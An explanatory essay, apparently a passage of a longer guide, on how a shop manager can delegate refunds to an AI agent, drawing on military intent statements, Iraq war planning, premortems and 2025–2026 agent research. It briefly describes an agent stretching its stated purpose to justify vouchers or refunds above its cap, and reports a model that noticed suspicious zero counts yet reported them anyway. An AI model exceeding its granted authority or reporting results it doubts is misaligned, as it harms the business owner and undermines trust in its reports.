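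| The Iraqi regime has a capability in weapons of mass destruction | Failed: inspectors found no stockpiles and no active weapons programmes |

The planners also projected that American forces would fall from 270,000 to 5,000 within 45 months of the invasion, by December 2006, according to a slide described in Gulf News' *US planned 2006 Iraq exit*. About 140,000 were still there that month, according to Salon (2007), and in January the president asked for 21,500 more. Alongside this projection, the planners expected a representative government to be in place and the Iraqi army to be keeping the peace, as Truthdig's *Prewar Slide Show Exposes Iraq Fantasy* recounts. Yet the slides variously give the length of the post-war phase as "unknown" and "months".

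The assumption about a government was certainly essential, but the planners had reason to doubt it was realistic. The existing war plan had called for more than 380,000 troops. In 1999 General Anthony Zinni, then head of Central Command, organised a war game because he saw gaps in that plan, particularly in keeping order in Iraq after the war. Battle and Blanton sum up the result as 400,000 troops "and still a mess".

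The published evidence doesn't show that writing the assumptions down led anyone to revise the plan. In December 2002 Lieutenant General David McKiernan argued for a larger invasion force, and by the end of the month Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had essentially agreed. But Battle and Blanton's chronology presents this change as part of a long dispute over the size and timing of the invasion, and doesn't connect it with any entry on the list. The assumption about a provisional government had a built-in deadline. Anyone who checked it the day before the invasion would have found it false, but the invasion went ahead. The slides are briefings and not the complete war plan, so some officer may have raised the matter elsewhere.

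The planners treated allied support differently, drawing up "robust", "reduced" and "unilateral" versions of the plan according to how much help other countries would give. On 1 March 2003 Turkey's parliament declined to let American troops invade from Turkish territory. The division meant for that route went to Kuwait instead and entered Iraq in April, too late for most of the invasion. Turkey's answer had come late, but the planners had at least planned for allies to refuse. Battle and Blanton describe no comparable alternative plan in case Iraq had no provisional government.

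The assumption about weapons justified the war but didn't shape the plan either. Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor, historians of the war whom Battle and Blanton quote, observe that the United States lacked the troops to secure the hundreds of suspected weapons sites. If the assumption had been true, the weapons might have disappeared across the border.

Several features of the planning made the list easy to ignore. One slide describes the effort as "limited to a very small group", so few outsiders could challenge it. Central Command also relied on another department to produce a government. McKiernan later complained that commanders received slides instead of proper orders. The Americans themselves dissolved the Iraqi army, which suggests that a list of assumptions should cover what colleagues will do as well as outsiders.

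### An intent statement and three assumptions for the refund agent

Using Klein's script, the manager might write:

> I want people with ordinary returns to get their money quickly, so that they shop here again. When I come back, every ordinary request should have been settled within two days, and the shop should have paid only what ordinary returns cost. If something looks unusual, hold the payment and tell the customer we are looking into it, because a delay will hurt us less than a wrong payment. Don't leave anyone without an answer. You may hold refunds on your own judgement, but don't raise the cap or offer anything else as compensation.

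This gives the purpose, the desired outcome, a key decision, an antigoal and some constraints. It leaves out the steps, which are in her instructions. It also ranks speed against cost, so an agent that has to sacrifice one doesn't have to guess which she cares about more.

Her reasons for the plan go into the assumptions. The three below pass the tests, and each has a question and a branch.

| Assumption | Why it is realistic and essential | Question and deadline | Branch if it is false |
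|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shop's own policy decides how a refund works | True of every return last year; if another company pays, customers may have to go there | Has a supplier announced a recall or a repayment scheme? Check before each day's payments go out | Hold refunds on that product and ask Sam whether to send customers to the supplier |
| No product brings more than eight requests a week | True outside the Christmas season; a larger number suggests a common cause | How many requests has each product had this week? Check before each approval | Hold further refunds on that product, read the reasons customers give, and ask Sam one question about all of them |
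| Sam, the colleague in charge, answers within four hours | He is at work for all four weeks; the other two branches depend on him | Has he answered? Check four hours after each question | Keep holding, tell customers about the delay, and send the manager a text message |

The assumption about Sam is included because branch plans have their own assumptions. If he falls ill in the week of the recall, the agent could detect the problem but have nobody to ask.

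When the recall begins, the ninth refund request for the product contradicts the assumption about numbers, even if the agent has missed the manufacturer's notice. The agent holds that refund, finds that customers are quoting a safety warning, and asks Sam what to do about the whole group. If he knows about the reimbursement scheme, he tells the agent to send the customers to the manufacturer. If he doesn't answer, the agent can still follow the intent statement in the meantime by writing to the customers, keeping the money and carrying on with ordinary returns.

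### When the subordinate is an AI agent

The battalion study found that officers in the same army disagreed over the word "delay" despite sharing years of training. An AI agent may know the military definition better than they do, but it hasn't learned how the manager uses words in her shop. By "hold the payment" she means that the agent should postpone it and tell the customer, but an agent could also take this to mean refusing the request or leaving it unanswered in a queue. Her statement therefore has to spell out ordinary verbs that an experienced assistant would understand from watching her work.

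One military convention is risky to copy. A subordinate's planners normally treat the higher commander's assumptions as facts, which saves every level from reopening the same questions. An agent that took "about 30 requests a week" as a fact might dismiss the extra 370 as duplicates or a counting error. The manager should label her assumptions as guesses and ask the agent to report evidence against them.

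Intent should also give an agent less freedom than it gives an officer. Armies state intent partly so that subordinates will depart from orders that no longer make sense. But an agent could argue persuasively that "so that they shop here again" justifies vouchers, free delivery or a refund above the cap. It is safer to let the agent use the intent only to choose among actions that the grant already allows, or to do less than the grant allows. The agent will then sometimes have to hold off on a sensible solution until someone can approve it.

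Waiting for an answer often does little harm, because many office tasks are not urgent. A customer whose refund arrives a day late loses very little. In the battalion study, refusing to act without more information was a fault, since a company that waits may be overrun. Waiting could also do serious harm if an agent keeps a hospital's computers running, and the principal would need to say what that agent may do before anyone answers.

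Unlike a battalion commander, the manager can repeat Shattuck and Woods's experiment in a few minutes. Before she leaves, she can make up two surprises, write down what she would want done, and ask the agent what it would do. If its answers differ from hers, she can see which part of the statement to rewrite. Matching answers are weaker evidence, because the agent may behave differently after a week of routine approvals than in a short rehearsal, and she can rehearse only the surprises she thinks of.

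## Imagining that the delegation has failed: the premortem

When a plan looks sound, asking "What might go wrong?" may bring few surprises to mind. In a premortem, people suppose that the plan has already failed and write down why. Psychologists call this prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has happened and then explaining it.

### Klein's procedure

The premortem comes from Gary Klein, the psychologist who also wrote the script for intent statements. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), he describes how a project team should do it:

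1. Someone briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolitic.
4. The project manager reads out one reason, then each of the others reads out a different one, and they go on until they have recorded them all.
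5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein recommends the premortem largely because people who doubt a plan are often reluctant to say so. One of his teams was preparing software for military air-campaign planners. During the premortem, a member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

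People can be very reluctant to voice doubts even when little is at stake. McDermott (2023) recalls a class in which Klein handed out the day's agenda and asked for comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events and had explained them away.

### From a failure story to an assumption

Klein's procedure ends with a better plan. To get a record of her assumptions from it, the manager has to ask, for each imagined cause of failure, what she had expected instead.

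Suppose she writes, "A recall flooded us with claims." It is more useful to record the normal condition that the recall disrupted, a certain number of requests each week, than to record "There will be no recall", which covers only the event she happened to imagine. She looks up last year's figures and finds that, outside the Christmas season, the weekly count ran from 18 to 44. She wouldn't want a phone call about 45 requests, but she would about 60, so she sets the top of the range at 60.

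The recall story doesn't help her set the bottom of the range, so she needs a different story, such as "The returns form broke and customers gave up." Five requests in a week would be harmless if only five people wanted refunds, but they could also mean that the form had stopped working. She settles on 10 to 60 requests a week.

The range hardly depends on which disaster she imagines. If she had imagined a viral video of a burning kettle, she would have arrived at much the same numbers.

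She should also ask why the imagined event did damage. The recall did damage because of the manufacturer's reimbursement scheme, which reveals her assumption that only the shop's policy determines how a refund works. A manager who has never heard of such schemes will get the range from her story but miss this second assumption.

Some causes don't contradict any assumption worth recording:

| Imagined cause | What the manager had expected | What she does with it |
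|---|---|---|
| "A recall flooded us with claims" | 10 to 60 requests a week, and at most eight for any one product | Records it |
| "People got their money twice, from us and from their card company" | Nobody who asks for a refund has also disputed the payment with their bank | Records it, and gives the agent access to the list of disputes |
| "The agent was curt and customers complained" | Nothing about the circumstances; this is about conduct | Adds an instruction on tone |
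| "It rained for a month and hardly anyone came in" | Normal trade in the shop | Leaves it out, because she would have made the same grant |

The stories need not go into the record. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about premortems in government, warn that the results may leak and weaken support for a strategy, so they have run the exercise quietly and kept no written record. Leaks are less of a risk for a shop, but it would still be awkward for Sam to find "Sam ignored his messages" in the record. The record can instead include the assumption "Sam answers within four hours", which gives the agent the information it needs.

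### Where the 30% figure comes from

People who recommend the premortem often say it makes teams 30% better at identifying the causes of failure. The figure goes back to an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. Klein writes that they found a 30% increase in the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes".

Collins points out in *The premortem* that researchers compared people who imagined that an event had certainly happened with people who considered that it might happen. The first group produced about 30% more reasons for the event, but the researchers didn't assess the quality or correctness of those reasons. Someone who would normally think of ten causes might therefore think of 13, and the extra three could all be wrong.

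The claim has changed further in retelling. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 paper from a group of contractors who run sites for the US Department of Energy, puts the gain in the ability to identify risks at "up to 30%". By July 2026, the claim had become a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes (Salgin, Calzo and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*).

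### What the later experiments measured

Most later experiments measured confidence. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. According to Collins, students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons or only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

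Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among 53 students who read a university's plan for getting everyone to change their email passwords. The premortem lowered their confidence more than imagining success or doing an unrelated task did.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, which neither experiment could show because nobody carried out the plans. It is also of little use if people don't act on it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies Gandhi ran with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but did not affect whether people acted to improve their results.

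Real teams can be just as slow to act on the risks they identify. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams that found an average of 17.8 reasons their video game might fail. Excessive complexity was one of the main themes, yet few teams simplified their designs.

Gandhi also found that people doing a premortem tended to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. This tendency matters less for an assumption record than for a personal goal, since many planning assumptions concern outside events. But it could lead the manager to overlook her own part in a failure. She might write "The manufacturer announced a recall" instead of "I never gave the agent access to the inbox where recall notices arrive." She can correct for this by writing at least one story in which she is at fault.

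In the most relevant experiment, from 2016, Gallop and Bischoff assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which unexpected problems had occurred. Collins reports that the premortem teams were better at identifying those problems, and that expert judges rated more of their risks as both creative and plausible.

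This is evidence that a premortem can help people foresee the right failure, but it comes from one scenario and about 20 teams of specialists working on a problem in their own field.

The largest field record of premortems, EFCOG's review of 39 held at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, is inconclusive. The premortems took about three hours each and identified 1,232 risks in total. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and the rest from later reviews. However, the premortems were held first, so their participants had the first chance to find the obvious risks. EFCOG doesn't report how many of the risks materialised, or which problems occurred that nobody had listed.

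### Premortems by language models

Researchers have recently given versions of the exercise to language models, and here too most of them measured something other than foresight.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions about future events. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The premortem prompt improved the score by 0.008, from a typical level of about 0.21, but this improvement was not statistically significant.

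Kim, Kim and colleagues' *InvThink* (2025) prompts a model to list and analyse the harms its answer could cause before writing it. On harmful requests about finance, law and medicine, this prompt reduced one model's average harmfulness score from 3.12 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. The lower score indicates safer answers, but it doesn't measure whether the model listed the right harms.

Agents can also criticise their own plans before they act. *PreFlect* (2026) prompts an agent to compare its plan with a list of known error types and flag at most two critical ones. That limit keeps the agent from raising minor problems, but in an assumption record it could exclude an unlikely event like a recall. The listed errors are also mistakes in the agent's plan, whereas the manager needs to find mistakes in her assumptions about the coming month.

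Two studies from autumn 2026 test whether models can tell in advance what will matter. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models which factual questions their forecasts would depend on. They then had the models forecast each event many times and identified the questions on which the forecasts disagreed. After grouping questions that meant the same thing, they calculated the share of groups that contained both predicted and actual points of disagreement. The share was 13% for 59 basketball games, compared with 39% when the labels were shuffled at random. For 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, it was 40%, compared with 71% for shuffled labels. One of the 11 prompts for the Metaculus events asked for a premortem, but the researchers didn't score it separately.

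The predicted questions were often sensible, and some may have mattered to the outcome. The researchers counted every question equally, used mostly small models, and compared the predictions with the models' reasoning, not with what later happened.

*CruxBench* (2026) uses a more realistic test, measuring how far a prediction market moves once the answer to a model's question is known. Learning the outcome of an even bet gives one bit of information. Reber and colleagues report that the best model's questions averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picked the moment at random. Nobody seems to have scored human premortems this way, so it's unclear whether people would do better. For now, a manager who asks a model for failure stories should treat them as additions to her own list.

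### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts look for assumptions more directly, using the key assumptions check. They write down their current conclusion and list everything that must be true for it to hold, including unstated premises. For each item, they ask why they believe it, what could make it false, whether it may have stopped being true, and whether the conclusion would change without it. They keep only the assumptions the conclusion depends on.

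The 2002 sniper attacks around Washington are a standard teaching example. Investigators and the public were looking for a white van, and many people expected a lone white gunman. The attackers were two Black men in a blue car. Checking the assumption about the van could have shown how little evidence supported it before it narrowed the search.

The manager's conclusion is "It's safe to let the agent approve refunds of up to $500 for four weeks." For this to be true, the sales records must be accurate, customers must send the goods back, and the number of requests must stay near its usual level. This check produces assumptions directly, so there are no failure stories to turn into assumptions. It is also good at finding mundane assumptions that most people would miss when imagining a disaster, such as that the sales records are up to date.

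Its weakness is that the manager has to notice a premise before she can question it. "The shop is the one that owes the refund" may seem too obvious to write down. A story about a recall could draw her attention to it, but people writing such stories favour dramatic events over slow ones. The experiments above compared the premortem with brainstorming and lists of pros and cons, not with this method, so they don't show which of the two would find more of the premises a grant depends on.

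They would probably find different things. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) had two matched groups of five look for risks in the same London service for patients on blood thinners. One group spent two hours on what-if questions and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours working out how each step could fail and found 72. Each method missed more than half of what the other found, and neither list overlapped much with the risks that staff had already identified from past incidents and interviews. Some of the difference probably came from the people rather than the methods, but either way one session finds only some of the risks.

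### Ten minutes alone

A lone principal can do a useful premortem in ten minutes if she knows the work well and could recover from a mistake. A team session takes three hours, and most of that is spent reading out risks and agreeing what to do about them. The manager might spend a minute rereading the grant, four minutes writing failure stories, and the rest turning them into assumptions and deleting those that wouldn't have changed the grant. If she has time left, she can go through the six headings, from volume to other agents at work, to check whether she has missed one.

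She should imagine at least two kinds of failure. In one, the agent has paid out money the shop didn't owe. In the other, it has withheld money customers were entitled to, and they have stopped coming. People who worry about overspending tend to write about only the first kind unless they are asked for both.

A principal who does the premortem alone loses no candour, since she has no colleagues to offend. In a second experiment, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in how much confidence students lost when they did a premortem alone or in groups. But there were only 43 students, and the comparison didn't cover the quality of their reasons.

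She loses other people's knowledge. The air-campaign team solved its problem because one member knew about the laptops and others had already written a faster algorithm. If the manager doesn't know about the reimbursement scheme, she won't discover it by imagining a failure, whereas Sam may know about it from an earlier recall.

Outsiders also have less invested in the plan. In the study by Salgin and colleagues, one group designed a procedure to help clinic patients stop smoking, and a separate group of seven clinical staff held the premortem. The second group found 28 ways the procedure could fail and proposed 19 solutions, and the final version included 16 of them. EFCOG recommends inviting a "wild card", someone with broad experience and no direct connection to the project.

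The manager can get part of this benefit by sending Sam the grant with a short message: "It's the end of my leave and this has gone badly wrong. What happened?" He should reply before he sees her list, or he is likely to comment on her stories instead of thinking of his own. If a failure could put the shop out of business, she should get several people together before she grants the authority.

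## Letting the agent draft the assumptions

The manager can also ask the agent to draft a list. The agent has probably read about more recalls, disputed card payments and returns scams than she and Sam will ever see, and it can write the draft faster than she can do a premortem. But it knows less about her shop than either of them does.

In *assumptions_made*, Thacker proposed that agents attach a field of that name to their answers. In the example, someone asks an agent to book a table at Malone's next Friday. The agent has to guess which branch they mean, whether the children are coming and when the family likes to eat, and it would list these guesses with its response. Listing them then is early enough for a restaurant booking, because the user can still change it. A refund is harder to reverse, so the refund agent should list its assumptions before it starts work.

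### From request to draft

The procedure has five steps:

1. The manager describes the task and its limits, but doesn't yet let the agent pay anyone.
2. The agent lists what it takes her to expect while the grant is in use.
3. It marks the items it can check for itself, checks them and notes what it found.
4. It asks her about the rest.
5. She corrects the list, changes the grant if necessary, and then switches on the payments.

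A good draft for the shop might include these lines:

| What the agent takes the manager to expect | What led the agent to it | Check or ask |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 requests a week | Her message | Checked: last year's weekly count ran from 18 to 44 outside the Christmas season |
| Each day's sales are in the records by the next morning | Its plan to match receipts against sales | Checked: yesterday's sales are there |
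| Refunds can go back to the card the customer used | A trial on old requests | Checked: this worked except for a few closed accounts |
| The shop bears the cost of every refund | Its plan to pay from the shop's account | Ask: "Does a supplier ever pay for returns instead?" |
| Somebody at the shop can decide unclear cases | Its plan to refer them to a person | Ask: "Who decides while you are away, and how quickly?" |

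The agent can check whether an item is true, but not whether the manager relies on it. For example, it can confirm from last year's records that 30 requests a week is normal, but it can't learn from them whether she would have set a different cap for 400 a week. It may therefore have to ask her about an item it has already checked.

It can't ask about everything, though. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, offer a way to rank the questions. LHAW is a method for testing whether agents notice that a task lacks information. A model scores each piece of information in a task description as 0, 0.5 or 1 on two scales: criticality (would the task fail without it?) and guessability (could the agent work it out from the context?). It then calculates

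$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

Pu and colleagues use the result to choose which details to remove from a task, but an agent could use the same formula to choose its questions. The currency of the refunds is critical but easy to guess, so it scores 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. The remark that most requests come on Mondays scores 0 because nothing depends on it. Who pays for a return scores 1 if the agent cannot guess the answer. These scores are the model's own estimates, and an assumption the model doesn't identify gets no score.

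### The request, the plan and the trial run

The agent can draw its list from the wording of the request, from its own plan or from a trial run. The wording takes the least work to use. "About 30 a week" is an explicit assumption, and "anyone with a receipt" implies that a receipt proves the customer bought the item here. The agent should pay particular attention to vague words. If the manager writes "the usual refunds", it should list what it takes "usual" to mean. In tests with one model, Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could be harder for an agent than no mention of a file at all. Agents tended to make a confident wrong guess about the vague phrase, but when the detail was missing entirely, they sometimes noticed and asked.

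The wording covers only what the manager happened to mention, while a plan also depends on whatever must be true for each step to work. Before the agent can pay a customer from the shop's account, somebody must have recorded the sale, the account must hold enough money, and the shop must be the one that owes the refund. Pu and colleagues compared several ways of prompting an agent and found that it asked the user the most questions when it had to plan first. They suggest that planning exposes uncertainty. However, the agent completed the most tasks overall with the simplest prompt, and the more elaborate prompts helped mainly where it couldn't succeed without the missing detail.

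A trial run can reveal assumptions that neither the manager nor the agent would think to write down. The manager could copy last month's requests into a test account that can't send money and let the agent process them. The log of the files it opened and the fields it read would show what it had relied on. But a trial takes longer to set up, and it can't reveal problems that last month's requests didn't raise.

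### How AGNI finds what a successful run relied on

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, have automated this kind of trial. Their system, AGNI (short for Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), works with agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. It looks for the assumptions behind a successful run and then makes one of them false:

1. A model attempts a task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt passes an automatic test.
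2. A model reads the attempts and a reference solution, and lists the assumptions behind them. For each one, it records the evidence, which attempts relied on it, why it might fail and what the agent would then need to notice.
3. A model proposes changes that would make an assumption false. They may affect what the agent observes, which tools it can use, what it is allowed to do or how the system responds to its commands.
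4. A model builds the changed environment and writes a new solution for it. AGNI keeps the change only if the new solution passes the test and the original one fails.
5. A model makes eight fresh attempts in the changed environment, and at least one must pass. AGNI also checks that the successful attempts really dealt with the change and that none of the eight tried to cheat.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, plays all these roles. The filter in step 4 can be written with a test $G$ that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If $S$ is the original solution, $S'$ the new one and $E'$ the changed environment, AGNI requires

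$$G(S, E') = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad G(S', E') = 1$$

The first condition shows that the original method depended on the assumption. The second shows that the task is still possible.

In one example, the agent has to count the log lines that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The usual method is a text search, which assumes that the files use the common UTF-8 text format. AGNI saves them in UTF-16, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so the search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 noticed that the zero counts looked suspicious, repeated the search and reported zeros anyway. In another, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes, recognised the format and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. An agent that had written "The logs are in UTF-8" in its draft could have checked this before it started.

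Singh and colleagues tested seven models on 140 pairs of original and changed tasks from one collection. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 97.0% of attempts at the original tasks and 74.5% of attempts at the changed ones. The average across the seven models fell by 30.7 points, from 84.1% to 53.4%. On two other collections, the average drops were 26.0 and 16.5 points. These figures don't measure how often ordinary changes make an agent fail, because AGNI selected changes that made the original method fail.

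The researchers also repeated the first set of tasks with the change described in the instructions, but without advice on how to deal with it. They calculated how much of the lost performance came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{told}} - P_{\text{changed}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{changed}}}$$

Here each $P$ is a success rate. A model that fell from 90% to 60%, and rose to 81% when told about the change, would have recovered 70% of its loss. The average recovery was 71.7%, and individual models ranged from 59.2% to 82.1%. An assumption record would probably help less, since it would contain only the assumption, such as "The logs are in UTF-8", and the agent would still have to find out that they aren't. Agents often saw signs of an undisclosed change without revising their approach.

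The assumptions that AGNI found in GPT-5.5's runs were also relevant for the other models. On the changed tasks, more than 90% of attempts encountered the altered part of the system, and few succeeded without encountering it. A list of assumptions from one agent's trial may therefore stay useful if the shop later switches to another agent.

### Whose assumptions are they?

AGNI identifies what must be true for the agent's method to work, which only partly overlaps with what the manager is counting on. If the sales records are out of date, both the agent's method and the manager's plan fail. If the payment system renames a field, though, the agent has a problem to solve, but the manager would still have granted the same authority.

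By contrast, if someone ran AGNI on the refund task and tried a recall as the change, AGNI would throw it out at step 4 because a recall doesn't defeat the original method. The agent would match the receipts and pay refunds under $500 exactly as before, and it would pass any test based on the manager's written rules.

A trial for the manager's benefit needs a different test. The agent should look for changes under which its method would still work but she might not want the result, and ask her about them. For example, it could ask, "If 50 people returned the same kettle in one week, should I pay them all?" Only the manager can answer, so this test can't run automatically, but a handful of such questions takes her a few minutes.

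### How well models notice what is missing

The procedure depends on the agent recognising what it doesn't know. In the LHAW tests, models did this unevenly. Pu and colleagues took tasks that agents could make good progress on, removed one or two details, and ran trials to see which removals made the agents fail. They then gave agents a tool for asking questions of a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details.

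One set had 100 tasks that required calling outside services. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of them when given complete instructions, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. When details were removed, it solved 47% without the chance to ask questions and 78% with it. It asked in 73% of its attempts. On a set of software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its solve rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

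Frequent questions have drawbacks too. Pu and colleagues judged that GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything. The most common fault across the models was a poorly framed question, typically several questions packed into one. Newer models may do better, but the differences between models of the same generation suggest that a manager should test her own agent before relying on it to ask.

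In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search for sources and write long research reports. They first looked at how three junior researchers rewrote their questions after seeing an answer. The original questions most often lacked the scope, such as a place or period, followed by the precise technical term and the researchers' preferences for the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed such details from benchmark questions and sorted three agents' responses into "ask", "assume" (the agent states an assumption and carries on) and "unaware".

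"Unaware" was the most common response for every agent, and when an agent did notice a gap, it usually stated an assumption and carried on. The reports were less useful for the original question, especially when the scope or a technical term was missing, but the citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before. A reader who checked the sources would therefore find little wrong with a report that answered a different question.

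In three of the four conditions, the "assume" reports, which stated an assumption, lost more quality than the "unaware" ones. Stating the assumption may not have caused the loss, since agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, as Wen and colleagues point out. But writing down a wrong guess helps only if somebody corrects it before the agent acts on it.

A third study comes closer to the manager's problem, because the user is mistaken about the situation. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the customer's current account, which triggers overdraft fees.

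Sikes and Sreedharan tested small open models on planning puzzles. They gave each model the true situation, the user's mistaken version of it, and the plan the user imagined, then asked it to name the goals the user hadn't stated. Gemma-4-26B named all the hidden goals and no others in 18% of puzzles about stacking blocks, and in 55% after questioning another model that played the user. But Qwen3.5-27B's score on puzzles about planetary rovers fell slightly with questioning, from 56% to 52%.

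Asking also led the models to invent more goals. The share of Gemma's answers that included goals the user didn't have rose from 17% before asking to 33% afterwards, and Qwen's rose from 11% to 36%. This may be partly because the model playing the user sometimes gave wrong or confusing answers. None of the models asked anything unprompted, but the prompt had told them to name the goals, so they had little reason to ask. The study's most useful idea for the manager is the imagined plan. She could describe how she pictures an ordinary week and let the agent look for the expectations in her description.

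Most of these experiments test whether an agent can spot a gap in a request, and the manager's request has no obvious gap. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) shows why this matters. At every step, the agent gives one score for its confidence in the next action and another for its doubt that the request is complete. If the doubt reaches a set threshold, the agent asks the user. For example, an agent that can't choose between similar shirts should proceed with care, while one that doesn't know the customer's size should ask.

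The separate scores made agents better at asking when they needed to and not asking otherwise. On simulated household tasks, half of which lacked a detail, a combined measure of these two skills was 73% higher than with a single confidence score. But "Refund anyone with a receipt, up to $500" contains everything an agent needs to carry it out, so the doubt score would stay low on the first day and through the recall. The manager should therefore ask "What would have to be true over the next four weeks for me to be happy with this grant?" rather than "Is anything missing from my request?"

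### Can a second model find the gaps?

If the first agent overlooks something, the manager might show its list to another model and ask what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of review on medical notes. Software now drafts these notes from recordings of consultations, and a second model often checks them against the transcript. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound version and a version in which they had introduced one error by removing, adding or altering a fact.

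They tried eight designs for the checking model and counted how often each gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The designs were right 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. New wording, repeated votes and automatic tuning of the prompt didn't produce a usable check. The researchers say omissions are harder to catch because they leave no text for the model to examine.

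The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This replaced one open question with many yes-or-no questions. It still missed most of the notes with omissions. A single prompt that did all of this flagged 36.9% of them and 6.2% of the sound notes, while a version with separate steps flagged 24.6% and 2.7%.

The second model should therefore write its own list before it sees the first agent's draft. It could read the grant, the returns policy, the supplier contracts and last year's correspondence about refunds, list what the grant seems to depend on, and then check the draft for each item. If a contract includes a term that the manufacturer reimburses recalled goods only through its own programme, this check might catch the most important assumption.

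In Fox and colleagues' study, every missing fact was in the transcript. The manager has no document that contains everything she expects, so a second model can recover only what somebody has written down. It may also miss the same things as the first model, particularly if both come from the same developer. Sam may be a better reviewer, because Sam remembers things about the shop that nobody put in a file. Fox and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors.

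### What developers ask of agents

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects agents to fill in the details of an incomplete instruction themselves, while taking care over side effects in the real world. The *Model Spec* (2025) also told agents to act within an agreed scope of autonomy, which sets what sub-goals they may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when they must stop to ask. That scope would have given the refund agent clear limits, but it doesn't include the circumstances the user expects.

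OpenAI replaced that edition in October 2026 with one organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover the situation. A recall is such a situation, but an agent can have good judgement and still not know what the manager was expecting.

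The new edition may change less than its structure suggests. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two texts similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz also objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

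Coding tools such as Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code already offer something close to the procedure above. In their planning modes, the agent reads the files, may ask questions and proposes a plan before it edits anything. The user can approve the plan or send it back. The plan is a natural place to list assumptions, but it mainly describes what the agent will do. A programmer who approves "Move the customer table to the new database" may not learn that the agent assumes nobody is using the old database.

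The manager should therefore ask for the list herself:

> Before you start, list what you think I'm assuming about the next four weeks, including how many requests will come, who will send them, who bears the cost and who can help you. Check what you can and tell me what you found. Then ask me up to five questions, one at a time, starting with the one where a wrong guess would do the most harm. I'm here until six and would rather answer now than on holiday.

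The last sentence may matter more than it seems to. Pu and colleagues told one model either that the user was sitting with it and waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Compared with having nobody to ask, its average score for partly completed tasks rose by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive.

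### Does the draft narrow the manager's view?

The main objection to this procedure is that the agent decides what the manager thinks about. If its list covers late parcels, lost receipts and expired cards, she will consider those and may never think of recalls. A tidy list can also look complete, even though the agent cannot check whether it is.

A 1978 study supports this worry. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. Some of the diagrams lacked several major branches, such as the battery or the fuel system. People who saw the incomplete diagrams should have attributed far more of the failures to "all other problems", but they largely overlooked the missing causes and increased that category's share much too little.

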